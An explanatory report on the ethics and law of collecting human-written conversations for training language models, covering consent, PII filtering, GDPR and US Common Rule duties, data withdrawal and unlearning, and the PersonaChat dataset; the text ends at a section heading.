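# Consent, privacy and content rules when people are asked to write conversations for training language models

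## What is collected, from whom, and what can go wrong

A language model is a program that continues a text by repeatedly predicting the likely next word or part of a word. Developers first train it on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. After this stage, called pre-training, the model can finish a sentence but does not reliably answer a question. Developers therefore train it further, in a stage called post-training, on material closer to what people will use it for. Much of that material is conversation. Other models write some of it, and the rest comes from paid annotators, volunteers, and users of chatbots whose operators keep the transcripts. This report calls all of these people contributors.

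Much of what contributors write is open-ended conversation, in which they choose most of the topic and wording. They mention their jobs, health and relatives, and the transcripts may be made public. Projects rely on five safeguards to prevent harm: informed consent, notice about publication, protection of personal information, a right to withdraw, and limits on explicit, violent or hateful content.

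### What the conversations are for

In the simplest use, demonstration, a person writes a good reply to a question, and training shifts the model towards replies like it. For rankings, a contributor talks with a model, sees two candidate replies and marks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, a second program that scores replies, and then adjusts the language model so that its replies score higher. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023) describes this sequence as three stages: training on demonstrations, training the reward model, and further training the language model against the reward model.

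Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that rankings became common because people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one. A typical form has a five-point scale, from a strong preference for one reply to a strong preference for the other, with a tie in the middle. When contributors rank replies at every turn, the conversation continues from the reply they chose, so even a ranking task produces a full transcript of what they typed. Rankings work best when the replies come from the model being trained or a closely related one, so developers need new rankings as their models change.

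The remaining use is safety testing. Developers need people to ask a model for something dangerous, or treat it badly, to see how it responds. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, lists AI trainers, red teamers (people who try to provoke bad behaviour), employees and users among its sources of human feedback.

Models now write much of this material themselves. Lambert judges that model-written answers have largely replaced human ones as demonstrations, except for the hardest problems. The evidence on rankings is mixed. Academic comparisons find synthetic data about as good as human data, but the leading laboratories still treat human rankings as a competitive advantage. Tests still need people to establish the correct answers. Developers therefore still want human conversations, though the demand has shifted. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists chats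 from users who sent feedback or allowed the company to use their data. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read the privacy policies of six US developers and concluded that all six appear to train on users' chats by default. If so, a person can contribute training data without signing up for a data project.

### From contributor to model

A university team that wants several thousand conversations between people and a chatbot might recruit through a crowdworking platform, a website where people take on small paid tasks. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers about such work. Of the 100 who had collected free text this way, 53 had used Prolific and 47 Amazon Mechanical Turk. The platform holds the contributor's account and payment details, and the team usually sees only a code.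 A company is more likely to buy from a data vendor, which manages the workforce and delivers conversations in weekly batches. The vendor can hold both the contributor's identity and the text.

The contributor, an invented woman called Ruth, next reads a consent form and the task instructions. The instructions can be long and cover many corner cases, and in commercial projects the buyer and vendor agree on them. Any request to leave out real names or avoid sexual content should be made at this stage. It is also the last stage at which consent and notice of publication can affect what Ruth writes.

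Then Ruth types this:

> Can you help me write to my sister's new landlord? He can reach me at ruth.hale@example.org. Anna is the only vet in Thornmouth and has just found out she has multiple sclerosis, so she needs a ground-floor flat.

The message goes to the project's server. If the chatbot runs on another company's model, that company receives it too, and may keep, analyse or reuse it. Alzughbi, Park and Knijnenburg, in *Understanding People's Willingness to Participate in Human-LLM Conversational Interaction Research Studies*, point out that it is then unclear how long the text is kept and who has access to it. A contributor who gets help from a language model may also paste the task, and any personal details that go with it, into a service the project doesn't know about. Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 100 researchers, and 44 had seen crowdworkers submit text that appeared to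 come from a language model.

The team then filters the transcripts with software that looks for personal information and unacceptable content, and people read some of what it flags. If the software is a cloud service, its operator also handles the text. The team may keep the unfiltered original too, in which case a later deletion request from Ruth would need to cover that copy.

The team publishes the filtered file by uploading it to a public repository such as Hugging Face, which hosts datasets and models. Anyone who downloads the file then has a copy, including people the team cannot contact. Buyers of commercial data often skip this step because, according to Lambert, vendors' default contracts often forbid them to release the data.

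Last, a developer mixes the file with others and trains on it. The developer keeps its own copy and may reuse it. Anthropic states in its notice on model training that it may use the same material to train newer versions. It is less clear whether the model itself "holds" Ruth's message. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* describes a model as a large set of numbers that keeps no copies of its training text. That description is fair, but it does not rule out the model repeating that text. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, got an openly available model to produce text nearly identical to examples from its post-training. Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *RAT-Bench*, conclude that nobody can currently guarantee that a model will not memorise a sensitive passage and reproduce it.

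### What a filter finds in Ruth's message

Personal information is any information that identifies a person. A direct identifier, such as an email address, does this alone, while indirect identifiers, such as job, town and age, do it in combination. *What to Remember, What to Reveal* (2026) adds a category of confidential attributes, such as medical conditions, whose disclosure can damage a person's privacy, dignity or security. Anna's illness is a confidential attribute, and it is also a clue to her identity for anyone who has heard that a local vet is ill.

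These categories depend on context. A date of birth is normally an indirect identifier, but in a small group it can single a person out, as *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (2026) points out. In Ruth's message, the word "only" is the most identifying detail, because there are many vets and many people called Anna but, by Ruth's account, just one vet in Thornmouth.

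A pattern-matching filter searches for strings of a fixed shape, such as an email address, which has a run of characters, an @ sign, a domain name, a dot and an ending. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, note that this structure is often enough to identify an email address, whereas a detector needs nearby words about banking or payment before it can reasonably label an ambiguous string of digits as an account number. Nothing else in the message has a fixed shape, so many projects add a name-recognition model, which has learned from labelled examples to pick out people, organisations and places by the words around them. *One Size Fits All?* (2025) describes using both on transcripts of phone calls.

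| Part of the message | What it is | Pattern-matching filter | Name-recognition model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ruth.hale@example.org | Direct identifier of Ruth | Finds it | Not needed |
| Anna | First name of a third party | Misses it | Usually finds it |
| the only vet | Indirect identifier of Anna | Misses it | Misses it |
| Thornmouth | Indirect identifier of Anna | Misses it | Usually finds it |
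| multiple sclerosis | Confidential attribute of Anna | Misses it | Misses it |

Even the email address is safe only if Ruth writes it in the normal way. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) says that rule-based detection is precise for well-formed identifiers but brittle with misspellings, fragments and odd formatting. It would probably miss "Ruth hale at example dot org". Even if both programs work perfectly, the published text still describes the only vet in some town, who has multiple sclerosis and is about to move to a ground-floor flat. If Ruth mentions the town's lighthouse three messages later, a reader could easily work out that the removed name was "Thornmouth".

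Krčo and colleagues tested a range of anonymisation tools on invented texts that included chatbot conversations. When identifiers were written in plain, standard form, the tools removed most of the direct ones, and the remaining risk came mainly from indirect ones; on average, an attacking model could still single out the person in 44% of texts. The researchers built the texts around people whose details made them unusually easy to single out, so the figure is a poor guide to how often this would happen in ordinary conversation. The finding about which kinds of identifiers the tools miss is more useful.

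If the team replaces Ruth's platform code with "contributor 0417" and keeps a list that connects the two, the data is pseudonymised, because someone with further information could still identify her. Data is anonymised only if no one can reasonably identify any person from it. Destroying the list does not by itself anonymise the data, because the sentence about the vet is still in the file. Many datasets that their makers call anonymised are only pseudonymised, which matters legally because European privacy law still covers pseudonymised data. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) argues that no one can specify what counts as private information in free text, so removing identifiers lowers the risk by an unknown amount and never supports a claim of privacy. That may be too strong as practical advice, since a lower risk is still worth having, but it is a good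 reason to distrust the word "anonymised" on a conversation dataset.

### Why labels are easier to protect

A contributor who only sorts replies into "better" and "worse" gives the project a value from a short list. The team knows every possible value before anyone starts work. It can decide in advance which columns to publish, and no value in the column will turn out to be a sister's diagnosis. (A label can still expose someone if the team publishes it beside a detailed personal profile, but then the profile is the problem.)

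A conversation has no fixed list of what it will collect, and contributors may disclose things they had not planned to. Chatbots ask follow-up questions and use sympathetic language. Alzughbi and colleagues cite evidence that this draws out more personal disclosures than closed questions do, and that people feel less anxious telling a chatbot something stigmatised than telling a person. The same fact can also be worded in many ways. "She has MS", "the scan showed lesions" and "the neurologist was kind about it" all reveal roughly the same thing, but a filter that catches the first may miss the other two. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) compares running text with tables, where identifiers sit in defined columns. In running text, details such as a regular social activity or a recent job loss can lead an acquaintance to the right record even after every name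 has been removed. Longer conversations are harder to anonymise because each turn may add another identifying detail.

### Who can be harmed, and what each safeguard is for

Ruth could be harmed if an employer or a stranger traced the transcript to her, or if the work exposed her to something distressing. Anna is worse off in one respect, because the most sensitive fact in the conversation is about her, but she has never seen a consent form and may not know the conversation exists.

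People who only read the text can also be harmed. *Handling and Presenting Harmful Text in NLP Research* (Kirk, Birhane and colleagues, 2022) warns that annotators and researchers who work with hateful or violent material risk vicarious trauma, particularly when the exposure is repeated. The paper distinguishes harmful content that researchers seek, as in a study of hate speech, from content that turns up unsought. Researchers who seek it see more of it but can prepare, while unsought content may catch people off guard. Harmful content in open-ended conversations on everyday topics is of the unsought kind. A model can also pick up harmful content from the dataset, and someone unconnected with the project may then receive a reply containing a slur, a stereotype or private information about another person.

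Informed consent means voluntary agreement by a person who knows what the project will collect, how it will use the text, who will see it and what the risks are. It guards against drawing people into something they would have refused. Willingness to take part is a poor measure of whether informed consent has worked. When Alzughbi and colleagues showed 157 people descriptions of hypothetical studies, plans to use the data for model training made them more willing to join, despite the potential for leaks. Consent also covers only the person who gives it, so Ruth cannot consent for Anna, however the form is worded.

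In principle, consent includes telling contributors about publication, but this deserves separate attention because a general phrase such as "for research purposes" can hide plans to publish. Ruth might happily let one team study her message but object to strangers downloading it. The harm is exposure to an audience she did not expect, and telling her about publication helps only if she is told before she writes.

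Protecting personal information is the safeguard against re-identification, which means someone working out who a person in the data is. It covers instructions to leave out personal details, filters, and human review, and unlike consent, it can protect Anna.

Limits on content protect readers and the model's eventual users. Projects often enforce them with a moderation classifier, a program that scores text for categories such as sexual, violent or hateful content. The team chooses a threshold and removes any message that scores above it, or sends it to a person to review. Ruth's message would pass, because mentioning a vet doesn't fall into any of these categories. Kirk and colleagues caution that crudely removing words such as "sex" or "gay" can exclude the language whole communities use to discuss sexual health. Projects that test safety may also need text that other projects remove.

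The right to withdraw lets a contributor change her mind, perhaps after seeing what she disclosed. It covers both stopping participation and withdrawing data, and the second is much harder. A contributor who stops participating leaves the task before it ends and may lose some pay. If she withdraws her data, the team must remove what she has already written. Before publication, the team can do this only if it can still tell which messages are hers, so a team that destroyed the list linking codes to contributors to protect her privacy may have made withdrawal impossible. After publication, the team can correct its own file and ask others to do the same, but it cannot delete other people's copies. If a developer has already trained a model on her messages, deleting them from the dataset keeps them out of the next model but does not change the existing one.

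## What research ethics, law and professional guidance ask for

Ruth's enforceable rights over her message depend mostly on who collected it and where. A US university follows research-ethics rules, and organisations in Europe follow data-protection law. Either may also have agreed to the conditions of a conference or a recruitment platform. These rules overlap only partly. Research-ethics rules cover in detail what a person must know before she starts, and European law covers in detail what happens to her data afterwards. Neither covers hateful or sexual content in much depth.

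### Consent under the US Common Rule

The Common Rule is the main US regulation on research with people, and its current version dates from 2018. It is based on three principles from the Belmont Report of 1978: respect for persons, beneficence (the benefits should outweigh the risks) and justice (a fair spread of burdens and benefits). The rule applies to research that a federal agency conducts, funds or otherwise regulates. *Beyond Fair Pay* (Shmueli, Fell and colleagues, 2021) reports that virtually all US universities also apply it to their other research with people. The rule does not normally apply to a company that uses its own money to collect conversations for building a product.

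The text, in eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*, requires researchers to obtain consent before they involve anyone, in language that person understands and in circumstances that minimise "coercion or undue influence". The form must open with the key reasons for and against taking part, and must give the information "a reasonable person would want to have". It must also contain a list of specific items. For conversation writing, these matter most:

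- the purpose of the research, what the person will do and for how long
- any reasonably foreseeable risks or discomforts
- how far the team will keep identifying records confidential
- a statement that she may refuse or stop at any time, without penalty or loss of benefits to which she is otherwise entitled
- if the team collects identifiable private information, whether it might remove the identifiers and then reuse the data, or pass it to other researchers, without asking again

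The last item comes close to notice of publication, but it covers only passing data to "another investigator", not releasing a file to the public. The reasonable-person requirement should cover public release, since most people would want to know about it, but the team and its ethics review board make that judgement.

The Common Rule explicitly covers stopping participation but has almost nothing on withdrawing data. It requires the consent form to explain the consequences of withdrawal only "when appropriate". The federal Office for Human Research Protections advised in 2010 that researchers may keep and analyse what they collected before a person withdrew. So under the Common Rule, whether Ruth can have her transcript deleted depends largely on what the researchers promised in the form.

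Publishing the file also lets another US team study it without her consent, because the rule exempts secondary research on identifiable information that is publicly available.

### When conversation writing is research on people

These requirements apply only if the project is research, the contributor is a "human subject", and no exemption fits. Research means a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A university team building a dataset to study chatbots meets that definition, even if it never publishes a paper.

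A human subject is a living individual *about whom* a researcher either obtains information through interaction and uses it, or obtains identifiable private information. Researchers disagree over whether the information annotators provide is "about" them. Shmueli and colleagues quote a 2017 paper by Benton, Coppersmith and Dredze, who argue that annotators are not subjects as long as the research does not study the annotators' own behaviour. Shmueli and colleagues find the distinction less clear, because a worker who writes a story or composes questions reveals interests and cultural background, and Amazon Mechanical Turk automatically gives the researcher a record of how long each task took.

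Open-ended conversation is an easier case. Ruth wrote about her own family, so the team can hardly claim it obtained no information about her. Anna may be a human subject too, because the second half of the definition requires no contact with her. An ethics board can waive consent for someone in Anna's position if, among other conditions, the project involves no more than minimal risk and could not practicably go ahead without the waiver.

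Two exemptions could cover conversation writing, one for surveys and interviews and one for "benign behavioral interventions", which are brief, harmless tasks for adults who agree in advance. Each applies only if the team records answers so that nobody can readily identify the person, disclosure is unlikely to harm that person, or a board carries out a limited review of the privacy arrangements. A team that collects free conversation cannot be sure in advance that it meets this condition. The second exemption also requires that the researcher has no reason to think people will find the task offensive or embarrassing, so it is poorly suited to projects that ask people to provoke hateful or sexual replies.

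Few published papers discuss any of this. Shmueli and colleagues examined 6,776 papers published from 2015 to 2020 at three leading conferences on natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds programs to handle text. Of the 703 that used crowdworkers, 122 discussed payment and only 14 mentioned review or exemption by an ethics board. Some of the others may have had a review and not mentioned it, so the count is a better measure of reporting than of compliance.

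The paper expects the vast majority of NLP crowdsourcing tasks to be exempt from full ethical review, but it objects to researchers exempting themselves, because that decision belongs to the review board. It says researchers need to ask the board even if they pay workers, collect anonymous data or have no plan to publish. Even a worker ID is identifying, because Amazon used the same code across its sites and a web search for it could lead to the worker's product reviews. The paper rates writing tasks as more likely than labelling or evaluation to expose sensitive information about workers.

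The argument about who decides whether a study is exempt is a little weaker than it looks. The exemption section of the Common Rule does not specify who decides, and Shmueli and colleagues rely on guidance from the American Association for Public Opinion Research. Many universities reserve the decision for themselves, so researchers should still ask, though asking may not change much. *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol* (2021) reports that New York University's board confirmed that building NLP datasets through crowdsourcing is exempt from its oversight, including experiments on collection methods. Such a broad answer may suit tasks in which people write reading-comprehension questions, but it is a poor guide to conversations in which people may describe an illness.

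Shmueli and colleagues call crowdworkers' status as human subjects a grey area in some cases, and warn that treating every crowdworker as a subject could put universities at a disadvantage against companies. The *Ethics Whitepaper* (2024), a guide to ethical research on language models, presents their view less cautiously, as an assertion that crowdworkers are human participants.

A board can also review only what researchers tell it. Alzughbi and colleagues cite research in which many human-computer interaction specialists treated language models as everyday tools that they did not need to report to participants or boards. A board that doesn't know about the model cannot ask whether the company running it keeps the messages.

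### Consent and other legal grounds in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Whether someone is identifiable depends on "all the means reasonably likely to be used" to identify them, as a Council of the EU (2026) working paper restates the test. The law applies to companies as well as universities, and it protects both Anna and Ruth.

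The organisation that decides why and how the data is used, called the controller, needs a legal ground to use it. The GDPR lists six, of which four are realistic here: consent, a contract with the person, a task in the public interest, and the controller's legitimate interests, unless the person's interests override them. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The person can withdraw it at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as agreeing. Withdrawal does not make earlier use unlawful.

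A university may ask Ruth to sign a consent form because its ethics board requires one, while relying on its public task as the legal ground for using her data. Her rights depend on the legal ground, which a signed form does not settle. If the ground is consent, she can withdraw it. If it is public task or legitimate interests, she can object, and the controller must justify continuing. If it is a contract, she can do neither, but she can still ask for erasure once the controller no longer needs the data. The privacy notice must state which ground applies, how long the controller will keep the data, and who will receive it. The GDPR is clearer than the Common Rule on publication, because a notice that mentions only "the research team" would be wrong if the team plans to release the file.

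Stricter rules protect special categories of data, which include health, religion, ethnicity, political opinions and sexual orientation. A controller may not use such data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or research under a specific EU or national law. Ruth can explicitly consent to the use of data about her own illnesses, but not about Anna's multiple sclerosis. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that if someone collects data as a block and cannot separate the sensitive items at that point, a single sensitive item brings the whole block under the prohibition. Free conversation is collected this way, so the team needs either the research exception or a way to keep such details out.

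Other parts of the GDPR relax some rules for scientific research. A controller may reuse data for research even if it collected them for another purpose, provided it adds safeguards such as pseudonymisation. It need not inform people like Anna if doing so would take disproportionate effort. It may also refuse to erase data if erasure would make the research impossible or seriously impair it. The preamble's broad description of research includes technological development and privately funded work, so a company can try to claim these allowances for its model, though it is less clear how far it can succeed.

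### Erasure and data already made public

If Ruth withdraws her consent and the controller has no other legal ground, it must erase her data. If it has already published the data, it must take reasonable steps, given the available technology and the cost, to tell others using the data that she wants links and copies removed. A dataset team could delete her conversation, withdraw older versions of the file and contact known users, but the law does not require it to find every copy.

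Projects often set a deadline for withdrawal (PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with many models, allowed 14 days). If consent is the legal ground for using the data, people keep the right to withdraw after the deadline. In practice, they may be unable to use it if the project no longer knows who wrote which conversation. The GDPR does not oblige a controller to keep identifying details just to answer later requests. But if a writer can supply enough information to find their conversation, for instance by quoting it, the controller has to deal with the request.

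In a 2025 judgment on a dispute between the EU's data-protection supervisor and its bank-resolution board, the Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for a recipient who has no realistic means of identifying anyone. A conversation attributed only to "Contributor 0417" might therefore not be personal data for someone who downloads the file, but one in which the writer mentions being the only vet in Thornmouth would be, because the person could easily be identified.

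### The digital omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the digital omnibus. The amendments had not become law by early December 2026. The member states agreed their negotiating position in the Council on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but the European Parliament must agree its own before the two can negotiate. *Digital Omnibus*, a 7 December notice from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that Parliament's talks have paused because of divisions within its largest group, the centre-right EPP.

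The most important proposal for conversation datasets would have narrowed the definition of personal data, so that data that could identify someone would not necessarily count as personal. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council rejected this change and kept the existing definition.

The Commission also wanted to make research easier. Mondaq's *Insights from the EU Digital Omnibus Package* lists its proposals: a first legal definition of scientific research, automatic permission to reuse data for it, recognition of research as a legitimate interest, and lighter duties to inform people. A Council of the EU paper sets out the presidency's later proposal to base the definition on principles such as independence, ethical standards, transparency and verifiable results. A company that collects conversations privately and publishes nothing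 about them would struggle to meet that definition.

The governments' position on AI training seems to have shifted during the year. In March, Latvia objected that an exception for a single technology would undermine the GDPR's neutrality between technologies (Council of the EU, 2026). Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* describes an April draft in which the governments opposed a new article naming legitimate interest as a ground for training models. White reports that the October position clarifies the lawful ground for using personal data in AI training and allows some use of sensitive data, with safeguards. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, sums up the October result as more AI training and less data protection.

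The package still faces outside opposition. In LDH's *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026), consumer groups, unions, researchers and others jointly warn that it would considerably weaken data protection and add legal uncertainty. Turki's *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026) reports on a European Trade Union Institute study predicting that it would weaken workers' data rights. That would especially matter to paid annotators, who may need access to their own records in a pay dispute. For now, projects must follow the current GDPR.

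### Erasure once a model exists

Suppose Ruth's request arrives after a developer has trained a model on her message. Any claim she has over the model under the GDPR depends first on whether the model contains personal data. Hamburg's data-protection authority argued in July 2024 that language models do not store personal data, so rights such as erasure apply to the training files and to the model's inputs and outputs, but not to the model itself. However, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded in Opinion 28/2024 that December that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that regulators must judge each case.

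For a model to pass the Board's anonymity test, the likelihood of extracting training data about a person directly from it must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining such data through ordinary queries, intentionally or not. As with datasets, the assessor considers all the means reasonably likely to be used. A developer that calls its model anonymous has to document why, for example with the results of extraction attacks. Barbero and colleagues recovered near-copies of post-training examples from an open model, so a developer that trained on raw conversations should not assume its model would pass.

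The Board then considered models whose developers used personal data unlawfully. If the model still contains personal data, the breach may make later use of the model unlawful too. Another company that deploys it should therefore check how the developer obtained the data. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to its operation, though regulators can still punish the original breach. They can fine the developer or order it to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If that is impossible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset or the model, provided the order is proportionate. The opinion guides the national regulators who enforce the GDPR, but it is not legislation.

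In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo app Everalbum to delete facial-recognition models it had built from users' pictures. Regulators use such orders to punish companies for misusing many people's data, and an individual like Ruth is unlikely to get a model deleted by asking.

France's regulator, the CNIL, issued more practical but non-binding advice in 2025. A developer that still has the training data should consider retraining the model without the person's data, and may handle several requests together at the next scheduled retraining. If retraining would be disproportionate, the developer can instead filter the model's outputs to block the information, though this leaves the model itself unchanged. For models that others have downloaded, the CNIL suggests releasing updated versions and contractually requiring users to switch to them.

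Ruth's message is hard to remove from the model because it isn't stored in any one place. Training on it slightly changed a very large number of values, each of which other texts also changed. The only sure remedy is to train again without the message. This may be less drastic than it sounds, since conversations are usually added in post-training. A developer that kept a copy of the model from before that stage can repeat post-training without repeating the far more expensive pre-training. It would still have to rebuild any reward model that used Ruth's choices, and replace any synthetic text written by a model trained on her message.

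Researchers in machine unlearning have looked for ways to remove data with less computation than full retraining. In 2019, Bourtoule and colleagues proposed dividing the training data into separate portions, training a model on each, and combining the models' answers. To remove one record, the developer retrains only the model trained on it. The removal is exact, but the developer has to plan for it from the start, and a collection of small models is a poor substitute for one large language model.

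Other methods adjust a trained model so that it stops reproducing chosen material. In 2024, Maini and colleagues taught models facts about 200 invented authors, then tested several methods of making them forget some. None produced a model that behaved as if it had never seen the material. Zhang and colleagues found the same year that apparent forgetting can reverse when a model is compressed. They tested 4-bit quantisation, a routine way to shrink a model by storing its values less precisely. Models treated with forgetting methods designed to preserve general ability retained about 21% of the material they were meant to forget before quantisation, and 83% after it. The methods had evidently suppressed the knowledge more than removed it, which is a serious problem for a model that anyone can download and compress.

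A promise to "delete your data" can mean removing it from the dataset, excluding it from the next model, adding a filter to the current model, or retraining that model without the data. A consent form should specify which, because contributors will probably assume retraining, while developers usually mean removing the data from the dataset or excluding it from the next model.

### Conferences, platforms and industry guidance

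Researchers often first encounter ethical requirements when they submit a paper. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main professional body for natural language processing (NLP), has authors complete a Responsible NLP checklist. Authors state whether they reported the full instructions, how they recruited and paid people, how they obtained consent, and whether an ethics board approved the work or found it exempt. They also state how they checked for identifying information and offensive content. They can answer "no" with an explanation, so the checklist reveals omissions but doesn't forbid them.

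NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has a firmer code of ethics, under which researchers should pay workers at least the minimum wage of the data collector's country, minimise exposure of personal information, and obtain explicit consent for datasets about real people or explain why they could not. The NeurIPS paper checklist also includes questions about risks to participants and ethics approval. Both conferences can refuse a paper, but they have no power over a company that never submits one, and contributors have usually finished writing by the time the conferences review a dataset.

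Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, has voluntary guidelines on data work that start earlier in the process. The five guidelines say that companies should pay above the local living wage, run a pilot, choose suitable workers, provide tested instructions and maintain a way for workers to communicate with them. A pilot could reveal that people are disclosing more than the team expected. None of the guidelines deals specifically with publication or withdrawal.

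Recruitment platforms impose their conditions by contract. Prolific lets participants leave a study at any time by "returning" it, normally without pay. It restricts researchers from collecting direct identifiers such as names and email addresses, and expects study descriptions to warn of sensitive content. Prolific can suspend researchers who break its rules, so the rules have more immediate force than a conference checklist. But it cannot predict what people will type into an outside chatbot, and Ruth gave her email address without being asked.

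China's national standard on the security of data annotation for generative AI, GB/T 45674-2025, took effect in November 2025. It sets requirements for annotation tools, written rules, annotator training and checks on annotators' work, and it treats annotation for safety separately from annotation for usefulness. It is a recommended standard that supports binding measures from 2023, which require providers of public generative AI services to train annotators and to have consent or another lawful basis for personal information in training data. The standard deals mainly with the security of the data and the resulting model, and much less with what contributors may demand.

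| Safeguard | Common Rule | GDPR | ACL and NeurIPS | Partnership on AI | Prolific | China's 2025 standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding on federally supported research | Binding | Condition of publication | Voluntary | Contract | Recommended |
| Informed consent | Detailed contents; many projects exempt | One of several legal grounds | Report or justify | Clear instructions | Mostly left to researcher | Left to other laws |
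| Notice of publication | Partial: reuse by other researchers | Notice must cover recipients | Explain use of data | No specific guideline | Mostly left to researcher | Not a focus |
| Personal information | Adequate privacy provisions | Extensive duties | Report checks | No specific guideline | Limits on direct identifiers | Security of data and tools |
| Content limits | Disclose and minimise risks | None specific | Report checks and risks | No specific guideline | Content warnings | Safety annotation and checks |
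| Withdrawal | Stopping; data not guaranteed | Withdrawal and erasure, with exceptions | No specific rule | No specific guideline | Stopping, normally unpaid | Left to other laws |

Law in the United States and Europe gives less support to limits on content than to rules on consent or privacy. The Common Rule treats disturbing material as a risk to the contributor. This is reasonable, because annotators of broadcast news have reported nightmares about their work, as Shmueli and colleagues note. Neither the Common Rule nor the GDPR requires a team to remove slurs from a dataset before publishing it.

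### Whether paid consent can be free

Most contributors to commercial projects would not write the conversations without pay, so critics doubt that their consent is voluntary. The Belmont Report distinguishes coercion, a threat of harm, from undue influence, an excessive or improper reward. An ordinary wage is neither. People often accept dull or unpleasant jobs for money, and asking them to write unpaid would hardly show them more respect. Shmueli and colleagues cite University of Virginia guidance that treats payment as standard practice, as long as it does not become an undue inducement.

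The better objection is that some workers need the money. The *Ethics Whitepaper* describes crowdwork that often pays less than two dollars an hour and gives workers no effective way to challenge misconduct. Someone who depends on such work may accept a publication clause she dislikes because the next task has one too. The Common Rule lists economically disadvantaged people among those vulnerable to undue influence, and requires additional safeguards when some or all of the subjects are likely to be vulnerable in this way. Lower pay would reduce the temptation to accept a bad clause but leave these workers worse off, so it makes more sense to examine the conditions attached to payment.

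Under European law, consent is not free if a person cannot refuse or withdraw without detriment, and regulators must give great weight to whether a contract is conditional on consent to data uses that are not needed to perform it. The European Data Protection Board's 2020 guidelines on consent allow incentives but require the controller to prove that the choice was still free. Under the guidelines, consent from employees is more doubtful because they may fear the consequences of refusing an employer. Annotators who work for a data vendor can be in much the same position, even if their contracts do not call them employees.

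In Ruth's case, the team is paying for a conversation that it needs to store and read but may not need to publish. Her agreement to publication is weak evidence that she is content with it if refusing would lose her the fee, and much better evidence if she is paid the same either way. Letting people refuse makes the public dataset smaller and perhaps less representative, because people who write about sensitive matters are more likely to refuse. If the whole purpose is a public dataset, the team cannot offer this choice to everyone it hires. It should then state in the job description that the conversations will be published, before anyone spends time on the task, and avoid presenting a condition of the job as an optional permission.

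Pay also affects the right to stop. The Common Rule protects people who stop from losing benefits to which they are "otherwise entitled", but a team can argue that nobody is entitled to a fee for an unfinished task. US Food and Drug Administration guidance on clinical trials is fairer, because it recommends that payment build up as the study proceeds and not depend on completing it. A conversation project could easily do the same by paying for each turn.

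Contributors also know that researchers can reject their work. In a survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 44 researchers had seen answers they suspected were written by AI. Of these, 17 rejected submissions and seven withheld payment, although the signs they relied on were often unreliable. A contributor who could lose her fee because a researcher suspects her has a reason not to mention that a question made her uncomfortable, and to delay any deletion request until she has been paid.

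## Conversations written in invented roles: from PersonaChat to SEADialogues

If the team had asked Ruth to write as a retired sailor with two parrots, she would probably never have mentioned her sister's illness. An invented role gives people less reason to type personal information, while filters and deletion requests deal with it after it has been typed. Researchers have used such roles since at least 2018, at first mainly to give chatbots a consistent personality.

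### PersonaChat

In *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*, Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018) tried to fix chatbots that contradicted themselves and gave vague answers. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to invent 1,155 characters, each described in at least five short sentences. The team then paired other workers at random, gave each a random character to play, and told them to talk naturally and get to know each other. The team published the resulting 10,907 conversations as PersonaChat.

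In one example, the first worker plays a skier who likes Cheetos, has been to Mexico four times that year, hates Mexican food, and has a wife who "does not like me anymore". The second plays an artist who has four children and a new cat, walks for exercise, and loves *Game of Thrones*. The artist is about to watch the show with the children. The skier asks how old they are, and the artist says they are between 10 and 21. The skier has no children, so the artist jokes that this leaves the skier more popcorn, and the skier replies that it leaves more Cheetos too.

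Zhang and colleagues state that the dataset contains no personal information, because the characters are not the workers' real profiles and workers were told not to use personal information. They do not describe checking the transcripts. The children's ages in the example are not in the artist's profile, and a reader cannot tell whether the worker made them up or took them from a real family. The team does not discuss it, but having one worker write each character and another play it makes a true detail in a profile hard to trace to the person it describes.

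The team also measured how much a conversation reveals about the profile behind it. A simple word-matching program compared what a person had typed with their assigned profile and with wrong ones. It scored the right profile higher about 94% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. These matches revealed only invented details, but if the profiles had been real, the same program could have helped someone re-identify the speakers.

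The paper doesn't mention consent, ethics review or whether the workers knew the team would publish their conversations. A survey by Shmueli and colleagues found that such omissions were common at the time. When the team later tested its models, it secretly replaced one worker in each pair with a chatbot, so the remaining worker believed they were talking to another worker. Under the current Common Rule, a US university repeating this test could use the exemption for brief, harmless tasks only if participants had agreed in advance that the researchers might mislead them. An invented role hides a worker's identity, but the worker still needs to know who will read the conversation and whether a person or a chatbot is replying.

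### How much of the actor is in the role

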